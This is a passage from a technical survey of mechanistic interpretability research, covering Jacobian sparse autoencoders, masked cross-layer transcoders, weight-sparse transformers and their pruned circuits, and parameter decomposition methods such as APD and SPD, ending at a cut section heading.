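Farnik and colleagues trained two SAEs together, one on the input of an MLP and one on its output. To see how the features connect, one turns the active input features back into a vector, runs the MLP on it, and encodes the result as output features. The Jacobian of this calculation is a table of derivatives. Its entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output feature *i* changes when input feature *j* changes slightly. The training loss is:

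loss = error of input SAE + error of output SAE + (λ/k²) × Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

Here *k* is the number of features that each SAE keeps active on a token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is zero, the result is two ordinary SAEs.

For example, suppose a layer copies two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the input features are x₁ and x₂ themselves. If the output features are also x₁ and x₂, two of the derivatives are 1 and two are 0, so their absolute values add up to 2. If the output features lie at 45 degrees to these directions, all four derivatives have an absolute value of 0.71, and the total is 2.83. The penalty is therefore lower for the first pair of output features, which has only two connections, even though both pairs cover the same plane and the layer is the same.

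Computing the whole table would be impractical because, with 32,000 features in each SAE and 1,000 tokens in a training batch, it would have about a trillion entries. But each SAE sets all except its *k* largest activations to zero. A small change to an input feature does not affect an output feature outside the top *k*, and Farnik and colleagues set up the calculation so that inactive input features have no effect either. With *k* = 32, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token can be nonzero, about a millionth of the table.

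They also derived a direct formula for these entries:

J = (E W₂) × φ′(z) × (W₁ D)

W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weight matrices, D contains the decoder vectors of the active input features, and E contains the encoder vectors of the active output features. The middle factor, φ′(z), is the slope of each neuron's nonlinearity on the current token. Everything else in the formula is a fixed weight, so the connection between two given active features varies across inputs only through these slopes.

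Training a pair of these SAEs on the smallest model took 72 minutes, while training a single ordinary SAE took 33, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two SAEs.

### Fewer large derivatives

Farnik and colleagues tested the method on three Pythia models, with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. The derivatives of active features are almost never exactly zero, so the team counted how many exceeded small thresholds such as 0.01. The new SAEs had far fewer large derivatives than ordinary SAEs over 10 million tokens. In layer 15 of the largest model, the median pair of features had an average absolute derivative of about 0.0007, while one of the strongest pairs reached 0.4.

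A count like this can mislead, because shrinking every derivative also lowers the penalty. If every entry in the table were 0.015, halving them all would bring them below 0.01 without removing any connections. The team compared measures that add up all the derivatives with measures that depend mostly on the largest ones. If the derivatives had only shrunk, all these measures would have fallen at about the same rate. The team found that the derivatives had shrunk slightly, but that most of the change came from their becoming concentrated in fewer entries.

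With λ at about 0.5 for the largest model and 1 for the smallest, replacing the activations with their reconstructions hurt the model's predictions only slightly more than it did with ordinary SAEs. Larger values made reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output SAE, and the team could not explain why. Automatic scores for how well a language model could describe the features were about the same as for ordinary SAEs.

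The connections are less informative than one would expect from these figures. Farnik and colleagues published examples of pairs with some of the largest derivatives. In one pair, both features respond to the token before "'t" in words like "didn't". In another, both respond to "non-", and in a third, both respond weakly to parts of German names. Such pairs are easy to understand, but they mostly show a feature activating a near copy of itself. The team found the strongest pairs generally interpretable but considers interpreting them properly a subtle problem.

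### A slope at one point

A derivative measures the effect of a small change at one point, so a table of derivatives can miss a connection between two features. Suppose an output feature is 3 whenever the input feature is above 2, and 0 otherwise. When the input is 2.5, the derivative is zero, but lowering the input to 1.5 drops the output from 3 to 0.

Farnik and colleagues checked how often this happens by varying one input feature at a time while keeping the others fixed. Of 10,000 such feature-to-feature functions, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% were zero up to some point, then jumped and continued as a straight line. The other 2% had different shapes. The team also lowered input features by 1, a large change given a typical activation of 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs in the largest model, the derivative predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly. Most of the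 remaining cases seem to involve the same kind of jump.

The derivatives are therefore a good guide to the effect of one feature on a given token. They are still not global weights, because even a perfectly linear effect can have a different slope when other features change, as with the SAE features in GPT-2.

In the published statistics for layer 15 of the largest model, the median standard deviation of a pair's derivative across tokens was about 0.00026, compared with a median average size of 0.0007. This suggests that the derivatives vary moderately, but the comparison is rough because the median pair was active together on only six tokens in the sample.

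### Cutting the connections

A small derivative does not show that the model could do without the connection. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested this by cutting connections. They trained a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters on Shakespeare, and fitted ordinary and Jacobian SAEs around each MLP. They ranked the connections by estimated importance, kept only the top *n*, and measured how much the model's output changed. Repeating this for many values of *n* gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means fewer connections are enough to keep the output close to the original.

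| Layer | Reduction in area with Jacobian SAEs |
|---|---|
| 0 | −602% |
| 1 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 9.6% |
| 3 | −14.1% |
| All layers together | 8.5% |

The area for layer 0 is tiny compared with the others, though its result looks dramatic, and Fillingham and colleagues attribute that result to a badly tuned penalty. The overall improvement of 8.5% is modest. The area also reflects reconstruction quality, so a less accurate SAE can lose some of the gain from sparser connections. The difference between the two measures may also matter. The Jacobian penalty can be low if each token uses a few connections, even if they vary from token to token, whereas this test keeps or cuts each connection for all tokens at once.

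Fillingham and colleagues also proposed Staircase SAEs, which reduce connections without penalizing them. Each layer's SAE can reuse all the features from earlier layers, so a feature that passes through unchanged can keep the same unit. Across MLP blocks, this improved the score by about 60% after adjusting for the number of possible connections, which is larger because the later SAEs are wider. Without that adjustment, the score was worse than for ordinary SAEs in three of the four layers.

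### A mask over the virtual weights

Drori wanted each feature to depend on the same few earlier features on every input. He used Pythia-70m, which has six layers, and trained a CLT and an SAE for the attention output at each layer, with 4,096 features in each. During training, he ran these features in two ways.

In the ordinary pass, they read the original model's activity. In the masked pass, they read only the activations of earlier features, through the virtual weights that remain switched on:

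activation of *t* = σ(Σ Mₛₜ × V(s → t) × activation of *s*)

The sum runs over all earlier features *s*, σ is the nonlinearity that decides which features are active, and the formula omits biases. Mₛₜ is either 1, which keeps the virtual weight, or 0, which removes it. The replacement takes its attention patterns and its rescaling of the stream from the original model, so everything between two features is linear. It includes connections through attention but cannot explain where the model attends. Drori did not mask the stream's initial contents, so every feature can read them directly.

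To learn the mask, he gave every virtual weight a trainable score, which a smooth function converts to a number between 0 and 1. The mask keeps the weight if this number is above 0.5. This hard cutoff has no useful gradient, so the backward step uses the slope of the smooth function instead, a standard trick called a straight-through estimator.

The loss has four parts. Two measure how accurately the ordinary and masked passes reconstruct the model's activity, the third keeps the masked pass faithful to the ordinary one, and the fourth penalises every connection that stays on. Drori kept the ordinary pass partly because errors in the early layers would otherwise corrupt the inputs to all later layers, especially at the start of training.

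### A hundred connections per feature

Drori varied the penalty on the mask to get models with different numbers of connections. He examined one with a median of about 100 connections per live feature. A feature counted as live if it was active at least once in about a million test tokens. He took the first three live features from each of four sets to avoid picking favourable examples.

One feature in an attention layer responds to capitalised words after "of", and its strongest inputs are features for forms of "of". Another responds to biographies, especially the parts about education, and its connections lead back in two steps to features for words such as "university" and "faculty". Other links make less sense. For example, a feature for text after the letter "y" has a strong input from a feature for text after words like "digital" and "visual". Drori could not identify a pattern for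 one of the twelve features.

The "of" example also shows why the lists remain long. That feature has incoming connections from 169 of the 16,384 features before it, about 1%, and most of those 169 seem to respond to "of" in different contexts. A single feature for "of" could have replaced many of them. The training had split one useful direction into many narrow features, as it did with "during" in Haiku.

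Adding broad features might not solve this. Drori cites an argument by Lucius Bushnaq that a model may use both a general direction, such as "animal", and specific ones, such as "elephant". If a set of features includes both, their contributions overlap, so the reconstruction includes part of the activity twice.

Reconstruction improved as the number of connections grew, but the error stayed high even with no connections removed. The masked pass drops whatever the features fail to reconstruct, so each layer receives slightly wrong inputs and passes on larger errors. Many features were also dead, meaning they never became active. A similar number were dead in ordinary training, which points to a general problem with the setup, but more were dead in the masked pass.

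Drori calls the results ambiguous. He doubts that these circuits give much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary features, but says he didn't compare them. He expects a clear benefit only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

Memory is another obstacle. Two sets of 4,096 features have about 17 million possible connections, and the 12 sets form 66 pairs, so the model needs more than a billion mask entries. That is over 15 times the number of parameters in Pythia-70m. Doubling the number of features in each set would quadruple the number of mask entries.

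Drori suggests training without a mask at first, then considering only about 1,000 candidate connections per feature, chosen by how often features are active together. This would save a lot of memory, but it could exclude inhibitory connections before the mask could keep them, which is the problem ERA and TWERA had.

### What exact zeros provide

With Jacobian SAEs, the number of connections depends on the chosen threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001, and entries below the threshold still affect the output. In Drori's masked pass, a removed connection contributes exactly zero, so the 169 connections of the "of" feature are all of its connections to earlier features. Their weights are the same on every prompt, which makes the diagram global except for the borrowed attention patterns and rescaling.

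The mask can also keep a negative weight between two features that are never active together, if the weight improves the reconstruction. A weight between unrelated features that never appear together in the training data doesn't improve it, so the penalty should remove that weight. Drori presents this as an answer to the interference that Ameisen and colleagues found in their virtual weights.

The choice of how strongly to penalise connections is still somewhat arbitrary. But the features can adjust to the mask during training, and the reported error is that of the sparse model itself. Neither is true of removing weights below a threshold from a finished table.

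However, the zeros are exact only in the replacement. Pythia still passes all its features through the same 512 dimensions, so they still interfere with each other, which could matter on unusual inputs.

### Found in the model or imposed on it?

A reader of Farnik's post about her paper, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, argued that the training makes the autoencoders' computation sparse, not the language model's. A search through enough possible features may find a set with few connections whether or not the model's computation is organised that way. This objection applies to both methods.

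Jacobian SAEs keep the original MLP between the two sets of features. The derivatives come from that MLP's weights, so a small entry in the table of derivatives is a fact about the MLP, given those features. But the features may leave out some of what the MLP does, and the table doesn't cover that part. Farnik acknowledges that the method may miss important causal connections and leaves open how to tell whether a sparse graph is the true one.

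As its main check, her team repeated the experiment on models with randomly re-initialised weights. If the penalty alone created the sparsity, it should create just as much in these untrained models. The trained models had considerably sparser Jacobians, with both ordinary and Jacobian SAEs, and the penalty also made a larger relative difference in them. This is the best evidence that the sparsity is at least partly a property of the trained model.

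Another reader pointed out a weakness in this comparison. If training merely made an MLP's outputs smaller, all its derivatives would shrink and fewer would exceed the threshold, even though the computation would be no sparser. The team had checked for shrinkage between the two types of SAE, but not between trained and random models. Farnik agreed that more data would help and suggested dividing the derivatives by a measure that depends mainly on the largest ones.

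The objection is more serious for Drori's method, because the masked pass replaces the MLPs entirely and could reach similar results by different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, gives an example. The original network takes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. Olah trained a transcoder on this network with data in which 5% of the examples were the same input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that recognises this input and produces the whole answer at once.

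Training favors this feature because it replaces three active features with one. It produces the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. If the first number in the repeated input changes slightly, only the first output changes in the original network, but the special feature changes all three. Olah removed the feature by penalizing differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's. He does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model, since superposition probably adds small entries to the Jacobian that are not worth copying.

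Drori recognised that the masked pass might learn mechanisms that the model does not use. He relied on the ordinary pass to prevent this, since each set of features there reads the original activity and can depart from the model in only one nonlinear step. This limits how far the features can drift, but Olah's transcoder also had only one such step and still learned the wrong mechanism. Drori reports neither a comparison with a randomly initialised model nor a test of whether removing a feature from Pythia itself has the effects that the sparse diagram predicts.

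The reader who objected to Farnik's method also asked why one wouldn't prune the language model's own weights instead. Pruning would make the model's computation sparse by construction, but the circuits would then describe the pruned model, which may work differently from the original.

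## Weight-sparse transformers: networks trained with most weights at zero

Engineers can also train a language model to be sparse. The sparse model is then the one being explained, so there is no separate original that its circuits could misrepresent. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all the weights at zero, and read the circuits directly from the neurons and the dimensions of the residual stream (which they call channels), without an SAE or transcoder.

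### Keeping only the largest weights

The architecture is close to that of GPT-2. After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest entries of each weight matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero, with the same share kept in every matrix. Training still updates every weight, including those at zero, so a missing connection can return if its update is larger than the smallest weights that would otherwise survive. The model starts out dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

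The team also limits how many activations are nonzero. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, it keeps only the quarter of the values that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero.

Limiting the number of nonzero weights should reduce superposition, because spreading a feature across channels takes more of them. Suppose one neuron writes a feature and another reads it. If the feature is spread across 100 channels, the two neurons need 200 nonzero weights between them, but if it has its own channel, they need two. A dense network has all 200 weights anyway, so spreading the feature out requires no extra weights. Widening a sparse network can also give features more channels without adding nonzero weights, which relaxes the limit that made interference unavoidable in the toy networks.

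The model keeps one dense part, a table that adds a value to the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. The table means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens, and each of its entries is easy to interpret.

### Pruning the model to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks to look for circuits. In each task, the model must choose between two continuations. One task requires it to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another requires it to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, so that it follows the variable's name with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

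A node in these circuits is one neuron, one channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or one residual channel that a layer reads from or writes to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

For each task, the team trained a mask with one switch per node, using much the same straight-through trick as Drori's masks on virtual weights. The training minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. A node that is switched off is fixed at its average activation over the training data, which the team calls mean-ablation. The same switches apply to every prompt and token, so the result is a circuit for the whole task, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt.

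The team usually set a target task loss of 0.15, which means the pruned model gives the correct continuation a probability of about 86% on geometric average. For each combination of model and task, they ran 256 pruning jobs with different settings to find a small mask. They also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's final scores, and say it is unclear whether this is principled.

The researchers then compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary Python code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, averaged over the tasks. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the network badly damaged performance on its task. At least by this test, the circuits are therefore both sufficient and necessary for these tasks.

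A small circuit may still be hard to understand, so the team chose three that looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each.

### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit is small enough to describe completely. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps.

1. The first MLP layer reads the embedding of the token that opens the string, which is a bracket followed by a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron is positive for both kinds, so it detects that a string has opened. Another is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one, so it records the type.
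2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening mark, wherever it is, and copies the type to the last token. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value that of the single one.

This accounts for both where the head attends and what it carries, which Haiku's virtual weights could not do. Gao and colleagues also checked the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value on all the training data, which raised the loss by only 0.000026 nats per token.

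The circuit's main components are the two neurons, one paired query and key channel, and one value channel. Together they have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because a person could look at all 41, the team is optimistic that someone could have found this circuit from the weights without having the task in mind, which is what the global reading of weights was supposed to make possible. They did not test this, and the other 32 edges presumably serve purposes that the task does not reveal.

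One of the circuit's nodes keeps its meaning across the full training data, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The team picked this node as a good example, and not every node is as easy to interpret.

### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model has to end a list with one closing bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. The circuit measures how deeply nested the list is:

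1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels.
2. A value channel in layer 2 adds these up. Its attention head has a query close to zero and the same key everywhere, so it attends equally to all the tokens so far. The head's output is therefore an average, which it writes to a channel for list depth.
3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. This head has an attention sink, a learned constant that competes with the tokens for attention. If the depth is small, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. If the depth is large enough, the head attends to the tokens instead and raises the score of the double closing bracket.

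Because the layer-2 head averages instead of counting, the depth signal is proportional to:

number of opening brackets so far / number of tokens so far

Suppose that after 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives a signal of 0.05 and a nested list with two gives 0.10, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. If the nested list runs on to 40 tokens with no further opening brackets, its signal also falls to 0.05, and the model should misclassify it as flat. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the flat list should make the model classify that list as nested.

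Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. On long nested lists, the unpruned model often predicted a single bracket, and its errors tracked the activation of the depth channel. A stray bracket in a comment made it close a flat list twice. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists. The two confirmed predictions are better evidence than a low task loss, because the team derived them from the circuit and then tested them on the unpruned model.

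The bracket circuit is also much less isolated than it looks in its diagram, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges. The six channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The team left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 edges, because these seemed to repeat or amplify what the main parts do. They rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate, and they warn that such rescaling can hide superposition. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task.

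The third circuit tracks the type of a variable. One attention head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives it a value, such as `set()`. When the name appears again, another head attends to that copy and retrieves the type. The circuit's seven attention channels have 100 edges, and the team thinks this circuit, too, may be difficult to trace from the weights alone.

### The cost of sparsity

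In a network of fixed size, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and the survey by Barez and colleagues still lists this as an open problem. More training data lowers the loss but generally makes the pruned circuits larger.

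A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers, which a sparse model's scattered nonzero weights don't fill. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software could recover some of the loss, but the team thinks these models can never fully match the efficiency of dense ones.

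They therefore do not expect anyone to train a leading model this way. Gao wrote in a summary of the work that the aim is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Even that model might be hard to read. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a reply to the summary that the circuitry behind a model's goals and principles would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

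Not all the nodes have a single clear meaning. In the more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also do other things, though much less so than in dense models. The strength of a node's activation can also carry information, as it does in the bracket counter, so explaining when a node is active is not enough. To see how often this matters, the team restricted every node in a circuit to two values and measured the damage. The damage was smaller when the model had more nonzero weights. But circuits are smaller when the model has fewer nonzero weights, so changing the number of weights improves one measure of interpretability and worsens the other.

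### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models might still help explain dense ones, even if they cannot replace them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. The bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the channels of a working sparse network.

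The training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also runs hybrids, in which one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest, and penalises any difference between the hybrid's predictions and the dense model's. This pushes the two models to perform similar computations at the same depth.

The team tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense one. In the first test, a string opened with a double quotation mark, and they set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that marks lines starting with `if`, `while` or `except`, which end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to predict a colon after the line `return True`, though the effect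 was weaker.

These results, which the team calls preliminary, show that the bridge finds directions the dense model uses, much as an SAE might. The sparse weights could serve as the dense model's wiring diagram only if the dense model also connected those directions the way the sparse model does, and the results don't show that it does.

### Circuits that pruning creates

All the circuit sizes depend on the pruning method. Training a mask searches for a set of nodes that solves the task once everything else is frozen, and may find a solution that the intact model does not use. Gao and colleagues knew that their test was imperfect, and their circuits do not fully meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. That standard requires that one can replace an irrelevant node with any value it takes in the training data, not just its average, and that one can swap any two values said to have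 the same meaning.

In early 2026 Drori, who had trained the masked CLTs for Pythia, repeated the work on models trained on simple English stories. He used three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence;
- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names;
- deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then compared the circuits with the models they came from and found four kinds of mismatch.

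He first pruned a model for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss, but a 30-node circuit is still small enough to be mistaken for a real finding.

The circuit for the real pronoun task had a different problem. Someone reading it would miss the step by which the original model finds the name. The circuit uses one attention head, which attends strongly to the name in the original model. Pruning removed all of that head's query and key nodes, so in the circuit it attended to every token equally. The circuit still worked because the only value nodes that pruning kept are nearly inactive on tokens other than names.

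Some nodes also responded to different things in the pruned and original models. One node's activation was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the original its activation at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question.

The last test raises the most serious problem for predicting behaviour from a circuit. In the task with two names, Drori pruned only on prompts where one name was male and the other female. A circuit can solve these prompts with the correct rule, matching the gender of the first name, or with a wrong one, choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it could not have been relying on the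 wrong rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from these 77 runs gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

Rescaling the residual stream causes part of the problem. Removing most nodes makes the stream's values smaller, so the final rescaling multiplies them by more than it would in the original model, which turns a small push towards the right answer into a large one. When Drori held the rescaling at its original values, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. They generalised better in his largest model but worse in a smaller one, so this change alone does not fix the problem. A more general explanation is that removing hundreds of nodes at once gives the search many chances to find removals whose effects happen to cancel in a useful way. Methods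 that split the weight matrices are designed to prevent this by choosing adversarially which parts to remove.

Drori's tests do not apply directly to OpenAI's circuits, because he set deleted nodes to zero, while OpenAI set them to their average value (mean-ablation). He switched to zero early on because it usually gave much smaller circuits. He now thinks mean-ablation might have been more faithful, although it needed around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. He also stresses that the fault he found is in the pruning and is only weak evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea.

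His criticism applies most to the claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller, because nobody has checked whether their circuits are still smaller when they must also be faithful. The evidence for the bracket-counting circuit is stronger because predictions based on it came true in the unpruned model.

### One weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), listed for the ICML 2026 conference, does not use pruning. It examines whether a person can say when a single weight matters, over all of the training text and without choosing a task. The study covers OpenAI's Python model (about 99% of weights are zero), Drori's sparse story model (about 98%), a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's, and Pythia-70m.

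For each sampled weight in an MLP layer, they run the model with and without it and record how much the prediction changes at every token. They collect the token positions that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side. A language model reads these and writes 100 short Python functions meant to identify where the weight matters, such as one that checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`. The best function becomes the weight's description.

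To score a candidate, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the function returns true. If L is the model's normal loss, L₀ the loss without the weight, and L₊ the loss with the weight restored at those places, then:

recovery = 1 − (L₊ − L) / (L₀ − L)

They calculate the inverse score in the same way, but restore the weight only where the function returns *false*. A good description has a recovery score near 1 and an inverse score near 0. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it at the described places lowers the loss to 2.3401, the recovery score is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3409, the inverse score is 0.1.

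The final score is the lower of the recovery and one minus the inverse, and a weight passes if it scores at least 0.75. The function also cannot be true at more than half of all tokens. A function that picked tokens at random would recover a share of the effect about equal to the share of tokens it picked, so under this rule it would score at most about 0.5.

With 100 candidates, some will fit by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the winners on other text. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, uses the average score over ten further samples and requires it to be reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

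| Model | Text used to write the description | One sample of new text | Ten samples (robust rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, the figures for one sample of new text. The later abstract's "12 to 31%" doesn't match any of these columns.

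The gap between sparse and dense models persisted under every change of method tested, but the percentages are less reliable. They changed by up to 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the descriptions. Weights with a large effect were easier to describe, and in the sparse models about a quarter of these passed the strictest test. The dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large, as one would expect when the computation is spread across many more weights.

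Some descriptions of weights add detail that the neurons alone do not show. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Different weights matter for numbers with one, two and three digits. In the story model, a neuron that responds to verbs of speaking has 86 incoming weights, of which 20 had effects large enough to study. Six of these push the neuron up for words like "said" and "whispered", three push it down for verbs of thinking, such as "believed", and others respond to punctuation. The neuron's activation shows only the sum of all these effects.

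The method could miss weights that depend on more than a few neighbouring tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. No function that looked only at the current token could describe this weight (the best scored −0.98), but allowing functions to look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. The method would probably still miss a weight that depends on the subject of a sentence or on something much earlier in the text, so the rates may be too low.

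The objection to pruning doesn't apply to this study, because it removes one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model instead of searching for a set of deletions that gives the right answer. The only search is over descriptions, which are then tested on new text. But the study addresses a narrower question, when a weight matters, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that this does not establish what the weight computes. Removing weights one at a time also misses joint effects, as it did in the toy networks, and a list of described weights is not yet a circuit. They conclude that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they include the weights that are zero. Among the weights that have an effect, at least 85% did not pass the strictest test.

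### Sparse activations with dense weights

Limiting the number of active neurons is much more efficient than limiting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, keeping only the eight most active on at each token. For each of 100 neurons, a language model wrote a description based on the neuron's strongest activations, then used the description to guess which other texts would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for random guessing.

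Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat". Eleven neurons are enough to keep 95% of that word's probability when all the others are set to zero. In 15 more examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons. These circuits are about as small as those of the weight-sparse models, but each explains only one prediction, and the weights between the neurons are still dense. Choosing the neurons by search and setting the rest to zero also resembles the procedure that misled Drori.

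The model is more useful as a test of transcoders, because its real units are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on one of its MLP layers. Each had as many features as the layer has neurons, and as many active at once. On average, a neuron's true output vector had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the closest transcoder feature and 0.47 with the closest SAE feature. Transcoders come closer to the model's real units, but they still miss them by a fair margin, even under nearly ideal conditions. Any virtual weights computed from their features would contain those errors.

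### Making existing weights sparse

Training from scratch is the part of the OpenAI method that uses the most compute. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid it by starting with a finished model. They approximate a matrix W from the model as the product of two matrices, A and B, that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses the nonzero entries so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on a small sample of the model's activations.

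To compare this with sparse training, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and also trained a sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.8 million. After further training of the nonzero entries, their version had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for the sparse model. Their version used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse model used 2.9 billion, but the first figure excludes the text OpenAI originally used to train GPT-2.

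On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two models were about equally good. On the other two, removing the sparse model's circuit either did no harm or improved its performance, which suggests that the model was relying on other parts. The comparison tested only a mild form of sparse training, with about 32% of weights nonzero rather than 0.1% and no limit on activations, so these results may not apply to sparser models. Yan and colleagues also chose the sparse model's circuits by estimating each node's influence, and the OpenAI team had found that trained masks give far smaller circuits than such estimates.

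The factors make individual matrices sparser, but each unit still reads from and writes to GPT-2's own neurons and residual dimensions, many of which have several meanings. When Yan and colleagues examined six of the most important units for the greater-than task, four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, so some units can be interpreted by what activates them. They did not show that a person could read the connections between units across the whole model.

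## Parameter decomposition: splitting the weight matrices instead of the activations

Yan and colleagues split GPT-2's matrices into units that contain few nonzero numbers. Parameter decomposition also splits the matrices of a trained model, but the split depends on how the model uses the parts. It writes the weights as a sum of many simple components, chosen so that only a few affect the model's output on any one input. For example, a layer that doubles the first number in its input and triples the second is the sum of two components, one for each number. When the second number is zero, removing its component doesn't change the output.

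A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate a layer, so it can produce the correct output using different steps from the layer's, as Olah's transcoder for absolute values did. Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights into components. Removing some of these components leaves the model's original neurons and attention heads in place.

### Three aims

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each APD component is a full set of weights for the network, though many of them may be zero. Training pursues three aims:

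- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on each input.
- Each component is as simple as possible, which means that its matrices have low rank and that it spans few layers.

Without the last aim, the whole network could count as a single component, and every input would need just that one.

APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an output. It then runs the network with only the *k* most important components and trains them to reproduce the original output. Its two practical drawbacks are that researchers must choose *k* in advance and that every component takes as much memory as the whole network.

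### Rank-one pieces and random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, uses much smaller pieces. It splits each matrix W separately into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

For an input x, a subcomponent outputs (v · x) × u. It reads how far x points along v and writes that amount along u. The vectors v and u resemble the encoder and decoder of a transcoder feature, but there is no nonlinearity between them. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that are in superposition. A mechanism that spans several ranks or layers consists of several subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

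SPD also replaces the gradients with ablation. A second network predicts a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent on each input. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so it stays whole when g is 1. If g is 0, training may remove all, part or none of it, and the output should stay the same in every case. Because a penalty pushes g towards zero, a subcomponent should have high importance only if the network uses it on that input.

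### Components that cancel

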